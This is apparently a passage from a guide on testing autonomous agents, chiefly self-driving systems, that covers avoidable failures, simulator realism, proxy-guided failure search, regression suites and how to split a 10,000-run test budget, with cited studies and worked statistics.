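The tester should next read the trace and decide whether the agent really did something wrong. Suppose a rule requires a refund agent to call a particular identity tool, but the agent confirmed the customer's identity with another tool that works just as well. The tester should then correct the rule, and can apply the new version to the stored traces without new runs. The tester should also keep a record of the old rule and the reason for the change, because a real failure can easily be hidden by loosening the rule afterward.

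An agent sometimes fails a sensible requirement that it could not have met. If a pedestrian steps out 5 metres in front of a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour, the car needs 12 metres to stop, even if it starts braking instantly at 8 metres per second squared. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, found that most studies counted failures without considering whether the agent could have avoided them.

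Checking whether the agent could have avoided the violations can make a large difference to the results. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) compares three methods of causing collisions with the CARLA simulator's built-in driving program. An automatic check labelled only 24%, 31% and 40% of their collisions avoidable. The method with the highest share reached 84% when it tested a learned controller instead, so the share depends on the agent as well as the search method.

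One way to check whether a failure was avoidable is to run other agents in the same situation. If any of them passes, the failure was avoidable, but if they all fail, the question remains open. In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) developed methods for separating avoidable from unavoidable accidents, so that developers could focus on faults in the planner.

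A tester can also start a few seconds before the failure and search for steering and braking actions the agent could have taken to meet the requirement. These actions must not rely on information the agent didn't have. A driver who knew that a child was standing behind a van would slow down, but the agent may have had no way to know. Similarly, if an identity tool wrongly reports a match, a refund agent may have no reason to doubt it.

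To decide who was at fault in a collision, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses rules from the driving benchmark nuPlan. The tested car is at fault if it drives into a stationary vehicle or one ahead of it. It is not at fault if it is standing still, or if another vehicle hits it from behind while it is keeping to its lane. So a car that brakes sharply in its lane for no reason and gets hit from behind is not at fault, although it could easily have avoided the crash. Any contact with a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian, counts as the car's fault, even if no car could have stopped. These rules are useful for sorting thousands of collisions, but a person should still review the important ones.

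### Could the situation arise in use?

Searches can produce situations that would never occur. An engineering manager told Song and colleagues that critical scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can be unrealistic or unrepresentative of actual driving. A tester can compare each counterexample with the most similar situations in usage records, but the lack of a match doesn't prove the situation is impossible. A situation that occurs on average once in 10,000 drives has a 37% chance of being absent from 10,000 recorded drives.

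A situation can also become unrealistic during the run. In a test that replays recorded traffic, the other cars follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car drives more slowly than the car it replaced, the vehicle behind may hit it.

*AETHER* (2026) measures this effect in 656 pairs of simulated runs, one with recorded traffic and one with reactive traffic. Reactive traffic reduced collisions that were not the tested car's fault by 0.28 per run and hardly changed those that were. In the runs with recorded traffic, 200 collisions with other vehicles were not the tested car's fault. Of these, 98% were rear-end collisions, and the tested car had braked hard just beforehand in only 6%. The test set-up had therefore caused most of these failures.

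### From the simulator to reality

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. They distinguish false alarms, where a system fails in simulation but not in reality, from false confidence, where it passes in simulation but fails in reality.

A second simulator is an easy way to look for false alarms. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a lane-keeping model drove the same 70-metre road in three simulators. The car reached the end of the road each time, but it failed the test in two simulators and passed in the third. A disagreement like this shows that the result depends on the simulator, but a majority of simulators can still be wrong, especially if they share simplifications.

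Repeating the situation with the real system is the more convincing test. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) chose failing, marginal and safe cases from a simulator and ran them with a real car on a test track.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe runs on the track | Safe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 | 3 |
| Safe | 1 | 14 |

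One of the five runs that stayed unsafe ended in a collision. The simulator was clearly useful, since 62.5% of the runs it had marked unsafe were unsafe on the track, compared with 6.7% of those it had marked safe. But there were so few runs that, even if all of them were independent, the true share of simulated failures that carry over to the track could be anywhere from 24% to 91%. Results also varied between runs of the same case, so the uncertainty is larger still.

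Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend reporting all four numbers because the two kinds of error have different consequences. The bottom row can contain most of the real failures. Suppose a simulator marks 200 of 10,000 situations unsafe, and the proportions from the track apply to all of them. Then 125 of those 200 would be unsafe in reality, and so would about 650 of the 9,800 that passed. More than four fifths of the real failures would be among the situations that passed. The true share may be much smaller, because one unsafe run in 15 is weak evidence and Fremont and colleagues did not choose their cases at random. A tester can't measure that share without also running some of the passed situations on the track.

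The equivalent of a track test for a language-model agent is to run it on a private copy of the real software instead of imitation tools. The refund system should work as it normally does, but without real money or customers.

### Using a cheap system to choose expensive tests

In August 2026, researchers at MIT and the chipmaker NVIDIA published a method for deciding which situations to run on an expensive system when a cheaper one is available. Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, call the expensive system the target and the cheap one the proxy. The method works as follows:

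1. Run the target in a few random situations, and train a model to predict how badly it will do in others.
2. Select candidate situations unlike those the target has already run.
3. Predict how badly the target will do in each candidate, using both the model and results from the proxy.
4. Keep the candidates with a predicted failure, group similar ones, and run the target in one from each group.
5. Retrain the model on the new results and repeat from step 2.

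For step 3, the method looks at situations near the candidate. In n of them it has both the model's prediction for the target, ŷ, and the proxy's result, y. In k others it has only the proxy's result. Higher values are worse. The estimate is

mean of ŷ + β · (mean of y in the k situations − mean of y in the n situations).

If the proxy does worse in the k extra situations than in the n paired ones, the estimate rises, by an amount that depends on β. The best β is larger when the proxy's results track the predictions for the target more closely. With correlation ρ between the two, the estimate's variance is

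1 − ρ² · k/(n + k)

times what it would be without the proxy. Even with unlimited proxy runs, a correlation of 0.5 removes only a quarter of the variance, and a correlation of 0.15 removes about 2%.

The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods, but the gain was often smaller. On the nuPlan driving task, with 170 runs of the target, about 32% of the situations the method chose were failures, compared with 21% to 27% for the other methods. The proxy contributed little to that result. Its correlation with the predicted failures was only about 0.15, and without the proxy the share of failures was slightly higher, at 35%, though the failures were a little less varied.

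The proxy helped more when Parashar and colleagues looked for errors in detecting vehicles in real driving images, using synthetic copies of the images as the proxy. The correlation there was about 0.5, and the proxy raised the share of failures from 17% to 24%.

The study also tested a real four-legged robot that had to follow speed and direction commands, with a simulation as the proxy. In 30 runs, the robot failed in about 60% of the situations chosen by the new method, compared with 50% for an earlier method. About 20% of the new method's situations led to severe failures, while the earlier method found none. The researchers repeated this experiment only twice, so the difference in overall failure rates could easily be due to chance.

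### Removing duplicates

A search that has found one failure can easily find many more like it. For example, flat-out drives of the automatic transmission that differ only in their last two throttle settings count as the same failure. If the tester simplifies each counterexample by resetting to a standard value every setting that doesn't affect the failure, many duplicates become identical.

For the remaining counterexamples, the tester can compare when and how each run went wrong, or run a few situations that lie between two of them. If the agent fails in all of these situations, the two counterexamples probably belong to one failure region. A pass doesn't prove that they are separate, because the region may be curved. The clearest sign of a shared cause is a single repair that later removes both failures.

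Counting failures without checking for duplicates can make a worse search look better. In the vehicle-detection experiment, Parashar and colleagues left out the step that favours unfamiliar situations. The share of failures rose from 24% to 30–32%, but their measure of how widely the failures were spread fell from 0.78 to 0.48–0.60.

### Adding failures to the fixed suite

A confirmed failure belongs in the fixed suite, so that developers notice if it returns. The stored case should include the random seed, the versions of the simulator and the requirement, and how often the failure occurred on replay.

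The counterexample is a weak test on its own. The flat-out drive breaks the speed limit by only 0.2, so a slightly slower new version will pass even if nobody has repaired anything. The tester should also store nearby situations, including some in which the agent fails by a wider margin.

Similar situations that the agent handles correctly are useful too. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a driving benchmark, pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place and with the same traffic. Such a pair can expose a bad repair, such as one that makes a car stop for a pedestrian but also makes it stop on the same road when nobody is there.

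The tester should show the developers only some of the nearby situations and hide the rest. If a repaired agent passes all ten visible situations but only four of ten hidden ones, the repair is too narrow. The tester has to replace hidden situations once developers have seen detailed results for them.

The suite also needs pruning. If each round of testing adds 20 cases, a suite of 60 doubles in three rounds. Cases that every recent version passes, or that every version fails, don't help compare versions. The tester can move these to a larger set that runs once a month. Deleting them would be risky because old faults sometimes come back.

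Testers also need to allow for chance when they compare versions. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests gave inconsistent results. At that rate, up to three cases in a suite of 60 would be inconsistent, enough to regularly block good changes if developers treat every failure as a new fault.

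### Testing every code change

Many software teams test each change before merging it into the main version. A full search is too slow for this. At 30 seconds per driving run, 1,500 runs take 12.5 hours one after another. Extra computers help a fixed suite more than a search, because later runs in a search depend on the results of earlier ones.

In *Robust Testing for Cyber-Physical Systems using Reinforcement Learning*, Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) propose training an adversary once and reusing it. Unlike a stored counterexample, the adversary can react when the agent behaves differently. It receives a reward for making the agent break a requirement only if the adversary has kept to its own rules. In a lane-change test, for example, the adversary's car must be ahead of the tested car when the adversary merges. Without this rule, the adversary could always cause a crash by driving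 into the tested car's side.

They first tried this in the grid chase described earlier. The pursuer trained on a 4×4 grid against a player that moved two squares at a time. It caught the player from 163 of 240 starting positions (68%), compared with about 10% for pursuers that moved by random rules. Its success rate was still 68% when the player moved one square at a time, and 72.5% when the player moved three or four. On a 10×10 grid, its success rate fell to 9%, but a random pursuer's was only 0.3%.

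In the driving simulator CARLA, an adversary learned to make a car with adaptive cruise control hit it. After about two hours of training, the adversary succeeded 55% of the time. An adversary that succeeds half the time has a 97% chance of exposing an unchanged fault within five runs. Five runs take two and a half minutes, so developers can do them before each merge. If all five pass, the developers may have repaired the fault, or the agent may have changed so much that the adversary no longer works. Retraining the adversary overnight helps to tell which happened.

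A large change can also make old evidence from the track unreliable. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that retraining a driving system or replacing a sensor model may change which differences between the simulator and reality matter. Testers then need to repeat some comparisons.

### A plan for 10,000 runs

No single way of dividing a test budget is always best. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) compared testing in selected high-risk scenarios with accumulating miles of ordinary driving, and found that neither was better under all conditions. The following plan is for a tester who has a budget of 10,000 simulated runs for a new version and wants to compare it with the previous one, bound its failure rate and find new faults.

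| Part of the plan | Runs |
|---|---|
| Regression suite: 60 stored cases, five runs each | 300 |
| Random draws from the conditions of use, one run each | 3,000 |
| Five independent searches of 1,000 runs | 5,000 |
| Replaying failures and exploring around them | 1,700 |

The regression suite comes first because a badly broken version isn't worth testing further. Five runs of a case have a 97% chance of showing a failure that occurs half the time, but only a 67% chance if it occurs one time in five.

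If none of the 3,000 random draws fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. Using all 10,000 runs for random draws would lower that bound to 0.03% but leave no runs for searches. If three of the 3,000 draws fail, the estimate is 0.1%, with a 95% interval from 0.02% to 0.29%.

The searches should continue after their first counterexample, since the aim is to find different faults. If all five searches use the same method from random starting points and find nothing, another search like them could still have up to a 45% chance of finding a failure. It is sensible to use at least two methods, because every restart of the same method can fail if the score is flat. Planted faults would give a better idea of what the searches can find, but running one 1,000-run search for each of 20 planted faults could take 20,000 runs, so the tester has to do this separately,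 perhaps once for several versions.

Suppose the searches return 40 counterexamples. Replaying each ten times takes 400 runs. Four never fail again, three result from a badly written requirement, eight are unavoidable and five could not happen in use. Simplifying the remaining 20 takes 15 runs each, or 300 in total, and reduces them to ten distinct failures. The last 1,000 runs test 100 situations near each of these ten.

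If the tester draws those nearby situations from the conditions of use, the results can also help estimate how much the fault adds to the failure rate. Suppose the agent fails in 40 of the 100 situations near one failure, and such situations make up 1 in 5,000 of those it meets in use. This fault alone then adds about 0.008 percentage points to the failure rate. The 3,000 random draws had a 79% chance of missing it, so it is consistent that they found no failures and the search found this one.

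### When to change the plan

The best division depends on the cost of a run, the role of chance and the consequences of a failure.

| | Original plan | Runs cost 100 times more | Nearly deterministic agent | One failure is intolerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression suite | 300 | 15 | 60 | 300 |
| Random draws | 3,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 500 |
| Searches | 5,000 | 45 | 5,600 | 7,500 |
| Replay and exploration | 1,700 | 20 | 1,340 | 1,700 |
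| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Bound if no random draw fails | 0.1% | 14% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

If runs cost 100 times more, the same money buys only 100. Even if all 100 were drawn at random and none failed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3%, so the tester should look for failures rather than try to show that they are rare. The 20 random runs provide starting data for a search like that of Parashar and colleagues. They also show how often the real system fails in cases it passed in simulation. If the expensive runs are detailed simulations, Elimelech and colleagues' method of re-simulating only the part of a run that has changed could allow more runs on the same budget.

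Repeating a run adds little information when the agent is nearly deterministic. Running each stored case only once saves 240 runs, and replaying each of the 40 counterexamples only once saves 360. In the table, these 600 runs go to the searches, because adding them to the random draws would only lower the bound from 0.1% to 0.083%.

When even one failure is intolerable, the tester mainly needs to know whether one exists, and so uses most of the runs for searches with different methods. The tester keeps the 500 random draws because random sampling sometimes finds failures that guided tools miss. One confirmed, avoidable failure that could occur in use is then enough to stop the release.

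But finding no failures is not enough to justify a release in this case. If the agent carries out a million tasks a year, even a 0.03% bound on the failure rate allows 300 failures. The developers need another protection, such as a separate program that blocks the forbidden action or a limit on where the agent may operate.

### What to report

The report on such a test should let readers work out what the results cover. It needs to describe the distribution behind the random draws, including where and when the data was collected. It should give both the number of different situations tested and the number of runs, counting any runs used to tune the search. It should also describe the search method, the input ranges, the score, the starting points and any hints from people who knew the system.

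The report should also include searches that found nothing, with their lowest scores and the share of planted faults that the same method detected. It should list the situations that the tester excluded and the reason for each exclusion. Without this information, a reader can't tell whether the tester discarded crashes because they were unavoidable or because they were inconvenient.

For the original plan, a summary might read:

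> We drew 3,000 situations at random from journeys recorded in one city between January and June. The recordings contain no snow. None of the situations led to a failure, so the failure rate for such journeys in our simulator is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. Five searches of 1,000 runs, using two methods, returned 40 counterexamples, though two of the searches found none. We excluded three counterexamples because the requirement was wrong, eight because no car could have avoided the failure and five because the situation was impossible. Four more did not recur in ten replays, and we list them separately. The other 20 represent ten distinct failures. We have not yet tested any of them on a real car.
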